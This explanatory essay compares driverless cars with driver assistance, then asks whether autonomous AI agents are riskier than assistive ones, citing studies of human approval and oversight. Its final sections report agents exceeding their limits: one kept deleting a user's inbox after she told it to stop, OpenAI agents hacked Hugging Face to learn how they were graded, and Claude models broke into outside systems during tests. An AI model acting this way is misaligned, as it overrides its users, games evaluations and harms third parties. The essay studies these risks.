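On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her 20 feet underneath (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...*).

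Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and internet problems limited what most of the officials saw. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public to use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

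Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, but found that employees had not intentionally misled regulators.

Quinn Emanuel's review of the crash is a poor guide to whether GM, Cruise's main owner, pushed Cruise to grow too fast. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm also represents GM and that its review leaves out GM's internal discussions. According to the review, Cruise did not tell the federal regulator in a written report that its car had dragged a pedestrian until GM urged it to. This is the only episode in which the review describes GM influencing Cruise, and GM made it more open.

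The growth targets are better documented. Bloomberg's *GM's Cruise Dismisses 900 Employees, Cutting 24% of Workforce* reports that Cruise aimed for $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and planned to operate in more than 12 cities by the end of 2024. Someone who worked at Cruise told Mathews about an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023. Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Pushes Past Glitches to Map Robotaxi Expansion* reports that Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said expansion was limited by how fast GM could build cars, not by whether the technology was safe.

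Regulators and some employees had doubts at the time. Cruise expanded beyond San Francisco during a federal safety investigation, and in August 2023 California ordered it to halve its fleet after a car failed to yield to a fire engine. One former employee told Mathews that the cars "were not ready". Another said that Cruise tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, and in that period shrank or grounded the fleet over even small problems. After the October crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the cars, and Vogt and his chief operating officer replied that the data did not justify it.

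No public evidence links the revenue targets to the software's mistake. A company expanding more slowly might have had the same flaw, though fewer cars on the road would have meant fewer chances to hurt someone. The targets more plausibly explain what Cruise did afterwards, because a company about to enter a dozen cities has a lot to lose by grounding its cars.

It is also unclear how far the targets came from Cruise's funders. Company insiders blamed Vogt, who wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft, according to a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise*. But GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was also counting on revenue from Cruise to help double GM's revenue. GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, yet GM mostly let the company run itself. GM may have done more harm by supervising Cruise too loosely than by pressuring it.

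### Starsky Robotics

Starsky ran trucks with nobody in the cab but kept human drivers who could steer them remotely on the hardest stretches. In 2019, one of its trucks became the first to drive on a public highway with nobody on board. Gizmodo reported that the company had equipped three trucks and covered nine miles of a Florida highway this way. Starsky closed in 2020.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky's co-founder and chief executive, explained the company's failure in a farewell post, which Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020) quotes at length. By his account, Starsky spent two years on safety engineering that did not help it raise money, because investors rewarded new features. A $20 million funding round then collapsed.

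This is one founder's explanation of his own failure, and he gives others. He blames timing most, according to Mind Matters' *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* (2020). Investors were losing interest in self-driving as the promised breakthroughs failed to arrive, recent technology listings had gone badly, and trucking had been in recession for about 18 months. He also says that investors disliked the thin profit margins of running trucks. Starsky's remote drivers also had to be paid, so investors could have turned it down for financial reasons even if they cared deeply about safety. Nobody knows whether Starsky's trucks were safer than its rivals', because they drove so little.

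His complaint about features is still believable, because a startup can demonstrate a new feature in an afternoon, while a low crash rate takes years to prove. A fleet that averages one serious crash per million miles has a 5% chance of driving three million miles without one, so a startup would need to drive three million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its trucks were safer than that. With three trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year, this would take ten years, the typical life of a venture fund.

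Instead of looking at a startup's crash record, investors could ask about its safety procedures, such as whether it employs a safety manager or how often it checks on its test drivers. At Uber, the answers would have been alarming. But procedures show only that a company is trying to be safe, and a careless company can write an impressive safety plan.

### Why the fear of a crash may not be enough

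Investors do have a financial reason to want safety. One crash and Cruise's handling of it did much to destroy the value of GM's investment.

The direct cost was small compared with Cruise's spending. Mathews reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million and offered to pay a state regulator $112,500. GM had spent $700 million on Cruise in the previous quarter, so the settlement equaled about one to one and a half days of spending. Most of the damage came from losing the permit. So investors' fear of a crash depends heavily on whether a regulator is willing to stop a company from operating. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg died. But the NTSB found that the state had no process for reviewing the safety of such tests beforehand, and had not created one since.

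Even an owner who would lose everything in a crash may rationally take the risk. Suppose that launching now carries a 5% chance of a crash that ends the company, and that another year of testing would cut this to 1%. A startup that waits also has a 30% chance of failing to raise the money for that year, while a company with a rich and patient owner has no such worry. Their chances of survival would be:

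| | Launch now | Test for another year |
|---|---|---|
| Startup short of money | 95% | 69% |
| Company with a patient owner | 95% | 99% |

The startup should launch if it cares only about survival, and the other company should wait. Neither calculation includes the harm to people the car hits. An investor who promises money on launch, as SoftBank did with Cruise, gives even a well-funded company a reason to hurry.

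Investors may also be gone by the time a crash happens. SoftBank sold its stake in Cruise at a profit 19 months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, so the loss fell on GM. An investor who expects to sell within a year or two has much less reason to pay for safety work that will prevent a crash four years from now. In principle, a buyer would pay less for a company with safety problems, but only if it could find them. GM bought SoftBank's stake when it already controlled Cruise's board, so it had better access than most buyers would.

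GM's shareholders seem to have cared at least as much about spending as about safety. When Cruise cut 900 jobs in December 2023, GM's shares rose 5.5%, Bloomberg reported. Cruise presented the cuts as part of a slower and safer plan, but they also saved money, so the rise does not prove that investors were rewarding caution.

### Did patient money make Waymo safer?

Waymo's history seems to support the idea that patient funding is safer. Alphabet funded the company for years with profits from its other businesses, and Waymo outlasted most of its American rivals. In *Commentary on GMs Pullback from Cruise*, the transport researcher Billy Riggs contrasts Waymo with Cruise and its "really aggressive scaling strategy".

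But Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit also had large parent companies. GM was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise, far more than most startups can raise. The difference may have been that Alphabet did not need Waymo to succeed soon, whereas Barra had built Cruise's revenue into her plans for GM and Uber hoped that driverless cars would fix its finances. Uber and Cruise were also trying to catch up with Waymo, which gave them a reason to hurry regardless of who funded them.

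Selection bias is also a problem. If several companies take the same risks, some will have a terrible crash early and close, and the survivors will look careful. If a Waymo car had killed a pedestrian in 2018, Alphabet might have lost patience too, and people would now cite Waymo as a warning about relying on a wealthy parent company.

One way around this is to look at decisions companies made before anyone knew the outcome. When Google dropped driver assistance over worries about inattentive drivers, it passed up a product it could have sold years before a robotaxi. That suggests real caution, which Google could afford because its funding didn't depend on quick returns. It does not show that the funding caused the caution, because Google's engineers might have made the same choice at a poorer company and then run out of cash.

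Waymo also shows that investors can reward a good safety record once they can see it. A company that provides millions of rides a year can produce evidence of safety that Starsky never could. But the reward comes after a company has paid for years of testing, and a startup that needs new money every 18 months may not last that long.

Waymo's funders have since become less patient. The company now has outside shareholders and lenders to satisfy, and it plans to expand its fleet fivefold. If its crash rate stays low during the expansion, its engineering and habits probably matter more than Alphabet's patience. If the rate rises, the expansion would be an obvious possible cause, but so would pressure from the investors paying for it.

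## Are driverless cars safer than cars that assist a driver?

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, first planned to sell a system that would drive on highways while a person stayed ready to take over. It dropped the plan in 2013 after watching its own employees use the system, and concluded that keeping a person involved was less safe. People who argue that investors make AI less safe by pushing it toward autonomy usually assume the opposite. Researchers now have enough crash records to check whether Google was right.

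### Google's 2013 trial

Google lent cars to a handful of employees with long highway commutes. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, they could take their hands off the wheel but had to agree to keep their eyes on the road. Google warned them that it would watch them through cameras in the car and take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

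*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that Google employees testing the feature napped, put on make-up and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph. Some climbed into the back seat or out of an open window, according to a New York Times article quoted in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). Google ended the trial within a few weeks. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told Dave that people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

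At 56 mph, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and work out what is happening will travel more than 400 feet, which is longer than a football field.

Drivers have to take over when an assistance system makes a mistake, and Krafcik thought that better technology made this handover problem worse because people trust a good system too much. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one mistake in 1,000, so the car crashes about once every million miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles. But the driver, who has had nothing to do for weeks, now misses one mistake in 50, and the car crashes every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. If the system made a mistake only once every ten million miles, the car would be safer than either version even if the driver never intervened.

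These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate the dispute. A better system makes a supervised car safer only if the system's mistakes decrease faster than the driver's carelessness increases.

Drivers can also lose their skill. DSHR's Blog describes a hypothetical car that needs help once every 15,000 miles, which for many people is about once a year. After a year without driving, its owner would have to handle a situation too difficult for the software.

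In many cases the car doesn't alert the driver to take over, so the driver has to notice that something is wrong. Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for three years when the steering wheel jerked during a turn. He tried to take over, and the car hit a wall. He isn't sure what the software was doing, so the crash proves little about Tesla, but few drivers would have known more about the danger.

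### What let Google walk away?

Krafcik told Dave that the highway system had looked like a quick way to get on the market. Google gave up early sales by dropping it. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. A startup that raised money every 18 months would have had to go back to investors four or five times in those seven years with nothing to sell.

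Google could wait because it earned its money from advertising. It also sold no cars, so it had no customers to lose to a rival with better driver assistance. Tesla later sold a similar system for an extra $6,000 per car, by Jalopnik's count.

Krafcik is not an ideal witness to the decision. He joined in 2015, after the events he described, and Waymo first showed the videos in 2017, when it was promoting a driverless service. However, two former engineers told The New York Times similar stories.

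The trial also doesn't show that every supervised system must fail. It involved a few people and produced no crash rate, and Google's threat to take the car away differs from an alarm that sounds as soon as a driver looks down. Testing whether supervised systems prevent crashes takes far more cars.

### Assistance that waits for an emergency

Driver assistance includes two very different kinds of technology. Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings act only when something is about to go wrong, usually because the driver has made a mistake. Partial automation (Level 2) works continuously while the driver monitors it. IIHS (2024) points out that most drivers leave the emergency features on all the time but switch on partial automation only occasionally.

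The strongest evidence on emergency features comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Researchers matched nine car makers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

The researchers compared cars with and without each feature, using crashes that the feature could not affect as a baseline. If cars with emergency braking have the usual number of other crashes but half as many in which they hit the car ahead, the braking is probably the reason. This method partly corrects for the possibility that careful people buy better-equipped cars.

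Emergency braking cut these rear-end crashes by 49%, and by 55% where someone had at least a moderate injury. It has also improved, from 44% in older cars to 53% in newer ones. The other features did much less:

- Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by 8.5%.
- Lane-departure warnings alone had no significant effect on cars running off the road.
- Warnings combined with lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back, cut those crashes by 5.3%.
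- Adding lane centering, which steers continuously, gave a reduction of 4.4%, so it brought no clear extra benefit.

Car makers have a stake in these results, and because PARTS decides by consensus, any of them could block a study it disliked. But the emergency-braking figure seems reliable. A separate analysis using cars' actual mileage found a 50% reduction, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*, and IIHS found a 49% reduction for one popular Nissan.

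### Assistance that drives while a person watches

IIHS also used the Nissan Rogue to test partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, using police reports from 17 states. She looked at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent, on the highways where people mostly use it.

Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no such features, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. Partial automation may not explain the difference, because Cicchino found that the extra benefit was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely switch the system on. Below 37 mph, the system can center the car in its lane only when following another vehicle.

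Something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. She concluded that people should think of partial automation as a convenience feature until there is strong evidence that it prevents crashes.

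Her data can't show whether a system was on when a car crashed, and newer systems may be better. But an earlier study she cites compared GM cars with and without Super Cruise, a more recent system, and found no meaningful difference in crash risk either. These findings don't show that partial automation causes crashes. It may prevent some and cause others, or drivers may use it too little for any effect to appear.

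Tesla has published figures showing far fewer crashes per mile when its Autopilot system is on. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall that adjusted those figures for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap than Tesla had reported. In 2021, 26% of American driving took place on interstates, but only 10% of crashes did. If people switched on a system only on interstates, it would appear to cut crashes per mile by about 62% compared with driving in general, even if it did nothing.

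DSHR's Blog states that the cars in Tesla's small Austin robotaxi service, which had safety monitors on board, crashed six times as often as human-driven taxis. But IIHS found that Waymo was the only driverless-car company that published its mileage, so outsiders can't easily check any other company's crash rate. Tesla has since joined PARTS, which may eventually produce a fairer comparison for its driver assistance.

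### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the estimate of about 58 for human drivers.

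These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate because American regulators estimate that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

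That last step increases Waymo's advantage slightly. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. In the most recent, which covered 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

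Outside researchers have found similar results. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers in the same places. It also reviewed 736 crash reports from Waymo and its rivals to identify crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, though IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

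The result varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so both could be right, but I trust the San Francisco figure less than the overall one.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is reasonable for estimating how robotaxis affect road safety overall. But it doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a taxi with a sober professional driver. It also includes cars of all ages, many without automatic emergency braking.

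The closest thing to a direct comparison with modern cars is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurance company Swiss Re did with Waymo. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than cars of all model years, so newer cars closed very little of the gap.

The results by type of crash help explain why. The table shows PARTS's estimates for crashes with moderate or worse injuries next to Waymo's estimates for crashes with any injury.

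| Type of crash | Reduction from driver assistance | Reduction with Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 55% (emergency braking) | 48% |
| Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 8% (emergency braking for pedestrians) | 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists |
| Car runs off the road or crashes alone | 9% (warnings and lane keeping) | 97% |
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | PARTS did not study these | 96% |

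Emergency braking seems to match Waymo only for rear-end crashes, where the two figures aren't comparable. PARTS counted only cars that ran into the one ahead, while Waymo counts every rear-end crash, including those in which another driver hit a robotaxi. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and better emergency braking in other people's cars might prevent some of them.

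Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate figure for deaths. Drivers would cause three or four deaths at the national average rate over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few to tell whether a difference reflects safer driving or chance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's crash figures do not cover freeways, where it has had the most trouble. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). In May 2026, several of its cars drove into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled thousands of vehicles. It started using freeways again in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

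The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. A spokesman said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

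Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, which both seem to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), that recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal but briefly lost sight of the officer.

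None of the freeway incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected Waymo's crash rate even if it had included freeways. Past crash counts are a poor guide to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Some of these dangers can also persist after a company thinks it has fixed them. NHTSA is examining whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations happened after the update. It is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

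Driverless cars that run the same software share its faults. If one Waymo misreads a road-closure sign, thousands of others might too, whereas one person's mistake is little evidence that the next driver will make it. Fixes can also apply to the whole fleet, and Waymo could take every car off the freeway at once. A regulator couldn't do that nearly as easily with careless human drivers or with millions of privately owned cars that have driver assistance.

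### Where is the weak point?

Cars do not become steadily safer or more dangerous as they take over more of the driving. Emergency braking leaves the driver's role unchanged and halves one common type of crash. Waymo's cars have no human driver and prevent most injury crashes on the streets where they operate. Between these are systems that leave the driver little to do but still rely on the driver to catch their mistakes, and researchers have found no clear safety benefit or clear harm from them.

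Nobody has good crash data for cars with Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over, because these cars are very rare. Ford planned to build a Level 3 system after closing Argo.

Investors who push a company from partial automation to a finished driverless car may therefore be making roads safer. The danger is that the company runs out of money first and sells an unfinished system. Tesla can sell supervised software while its shareholders wait for robotaxis, so it has a reason to stay at partial automation for years.

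### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's safety record covers one company that survived, so it leaves out the harm other companies caused while developing driverless cars. In the IIHS data from 2021 to 2024, Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police and Zoox had 10, though outsiders can't calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage. Waymo's record also leaves out the death in Uber's 2018 test. Waymo's success shows that a driverless car can be much safer than a human driver, but that doesn't mean the next company's will be.

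The comparison also leaves out crashes during testing, because Waymo counts only miles with no human driver. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 25 happened while a person was supervising the system. Excluding these crashes is the right way to judge Waymo's service, but it omits some of the harm done in building that service.

Robotaxis might also add traffic by attracting people who would otherwise have taken a train. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit, but this understates how much it would have to grow. At an 82% lower injury rate, robotaxis would have to add about four and a half extra miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

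The biggest omission from this comparison is the total effect of cheap technology fitted to many more cars. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that 20 car makers had fitted emergency braking to nearly all their new light vehicles by the end of 2023, under a voluntary pledge. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, according to Automotive Fleet. Waymo estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes in its whole history. The 20,000 is a forecast of injuries and the 841 is an estimate of crashes, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

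Waymo prevents far more crashes per mile than automatic emergency braking does. By Waymo's account, rear-end crashes make up about a quarter of all crashes, so emergency braking that halved them would cut the total by only about 12%. Robotaxis would need to drive about 15% of the country's miles to prevent as many crashes as emergency braking would if every car in America had it. That is about 480 billion miles a year, or nearly 1,800 times what Waymo had driven in total by June 2026.

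Society can have both driverless cars and cars that assist a driver, and Waymo points out that private investors fund its cars. But those investors would have had little reason to fund automatic emergency braking. Car makers now fit it to almost every new car, so none can charge much extra for it, and no venture fund could expect a hundredfold return from a feature that every competitor offers.

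## Are AI agents that act alone riskier than AI that assists people?

Driving automation seems to be weakest when the car drives but relies on a person to catch its mistakes. An AI agent that answers email or edits files can put its user in much the same position. But Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about whether office agents should work alone, because a robotaxi does one job, while an agent with access to someone's accounts can do almost anything its user can do.

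### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people face more risk the more control they hand to an agent. They grade agents by how much the AI model decides. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the top level it writes and runs new code. They want developers to stop short of the top level.

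One of their reasons is that an agent that buys things for someone may need access to a bank account, which it could then empty. Steps that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that reads a calendar and posts on social media could reveal to burglars when a house is empty. Mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones, and people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right.

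An agent can also do harm before anyone steps in. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy, based on claims about agents that they collected from research, marketing and news articles and sorted under 14 values such as privacy and accuracy. They did not count accidents or otherwise measure the risk. Their scale of autonomy also doesn't measure whether a person approves each step. A coding agent that asks permission before running every program could reach the top level, while an agent that uses ready-made tools to pay invoices without asking anyone would not.

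In 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People prevented disaster by comparing separate warning systems and discovering the mistake. They had a second source of information, whereas a person approving an agent's next action often has only the agent's description of it.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets them all right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%.

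Now suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps, and the agent redoes any block of ten in which the person finds a mistake. Each block has a 9.6% chance of containing a mistake. If the person catches a share c of the faulty blocks, the chance that a finished block contains a mistake is 0.096 × (1 − c) / (1 − 0.096 × c). The table shows the effect on the whole task.

| Share of faulty blocks the person catches | Chance that the whole task is right |
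|---|---|
| None (no check) | 37% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that one mistake ruins the task, that the agent does no better on a second attempt, and that the person never rejects good work. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which would raise the 37% figure.

It also assumes that no mistake does lasting harm before the next check. If the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong client at step three, a check at step ten comes too late. One check just before an irreversible action may be worth more than ten at regular intervals.

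A more reliable agent can make the checker unnecessary. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish the task correctly 90% of the time without a checker, the same as the less reliable agent with a very good one. But greater skill only reduces mistakes. It doesn't prevent an agent from competently doing something its user never wanted.

### People as checkers

In the worked example a person can only improve the result. In experiments, people sometimes make it worse.

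*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. This doesn't mean that people did worse with AI than without it, and Martech Zone, a marketing site, was wrong to report that teams did worse than "either working alone".

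Results varied by task. According to MIT Sloan, human-AI teams tended to do better on tasks where people beat AI and on tasks that involved creating content. When people were worse than AI at a task, giving them the final decision lowered the quality of the result. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, which AI alone did with 73% accuracy.

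Those experiments ran from January 2020 to June 2023, so none tested today's models. AI has improved greatly since then and probably now outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say now worsens the results in more kinds of work than it did in 2023.

People can still add a lot if they form their own opinion first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because their different mistakes cancelled out. By contrast, a user approving an agent's next action reacts to a single proposal and may never work out what they would have done.

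In August 2026, Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the instructions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer had flagged. A third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

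| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| Approving what an AI reviewer flagged | 54% | 10.0 |
| Writing rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

People who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and still approved 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. Some of those approvals were probably reasonable, since 88% of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they approved 32%. About a third let the assistant permanently delete a timesheet, though participants who knew the files weren't real had less reason to be careful.

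Rules did worst because people mostly avoided making firm ones. They set 81% of their rules to "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

The AI reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. If the system had blocked everything the reviewer flagged without asking anyone, none of the seven would have gone through, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions the user needed.

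One reviewer's judgments of 18 scripted actions are not enough evidence that machines are generally better supervisors. Yan also had a model sort 120 real software tools by what they could do. A rule banning one category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it.

### Approval in everyday use

Professionals who use agents every day don't review everything either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Researchers call this approval fatigue. It resembles the inattention of drivers who have little to do, but it comes from having too many decisions to make.

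*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do to the files. People tend to report things that went wrong, so these numbers can't show how often automatic approval works without a problem.

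Experienced users seem to change how they supervise agents rather than stop supervising them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. This may be a sensible way to divide attention, as long as the user notices trouble before the agent does something irreversible.

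Comparing agents that act alone with agents that ask permission exaggerates the difference in risk when users approve prompts without reading them. These approvals give no more protection than having no prompt, and they let the developer say that a person was in charge.

### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing.

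Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself. The others relied on documents about the underlying model, if they had any. Tests of a model answering questions would miss many of the dangers Mitchell and colleagues describe, because those dangers come from an agent's access and tools.

The least information was available about the kinds of agent that tend to act most independently:

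- For chat assistants that can also use tools, 44% of the safety entries were empty. Several of these wait for the user after each turn.
- For agents that operate a web browser, 60% were empty. Some of these give the user no easy way to step in before the task is finished.
- For agents that businesses build into their own processes, 66% were empty. Once switched on, many of them respond to events such as a new email with nobody involved.

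Autonomy may not be the reason developers publish less about the safety of business agents than of chat assistants. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish the most about safety and make several of the chat assistants, while many business agents come from ordinary software companies that treat safety as a matter of data protection. A company that publishes nothing may still have tested its product thoroughly. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety.

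Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents in their index. One was Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Popular products attract more researchers looking for faults, so the count isn't a reliable way to rank the agents by danger. The index also leaves out products with little autonomy, so it can't show whether assistive tools cause fewer incidents.

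### Incidents during testing

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies and governments were testing agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded.

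*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

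These incidents support Mitchell and colleagues, because a tool that only suggested commands to a security expert could not have broken into anything. But they are a poor guide to how often office agents go wrong, because the testers had asked for hacking and the Claude models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records, mostly of tests and training, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

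People disagree about what caused the attack on Hugging Face. Many AI safety researchers blame a failure of alignment, meaning the agents pursued aims their developers did not intend. Many security specialists blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on security and think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a developer could make an autonomous agent much safer by limiting what it can access, without asking a person to approve each step. This is closer to how Waymo works than to how driver assistance works. However, the companies had these methods and did not use them well enough. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

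### Safe because they are limited?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models to be low. In October, the evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

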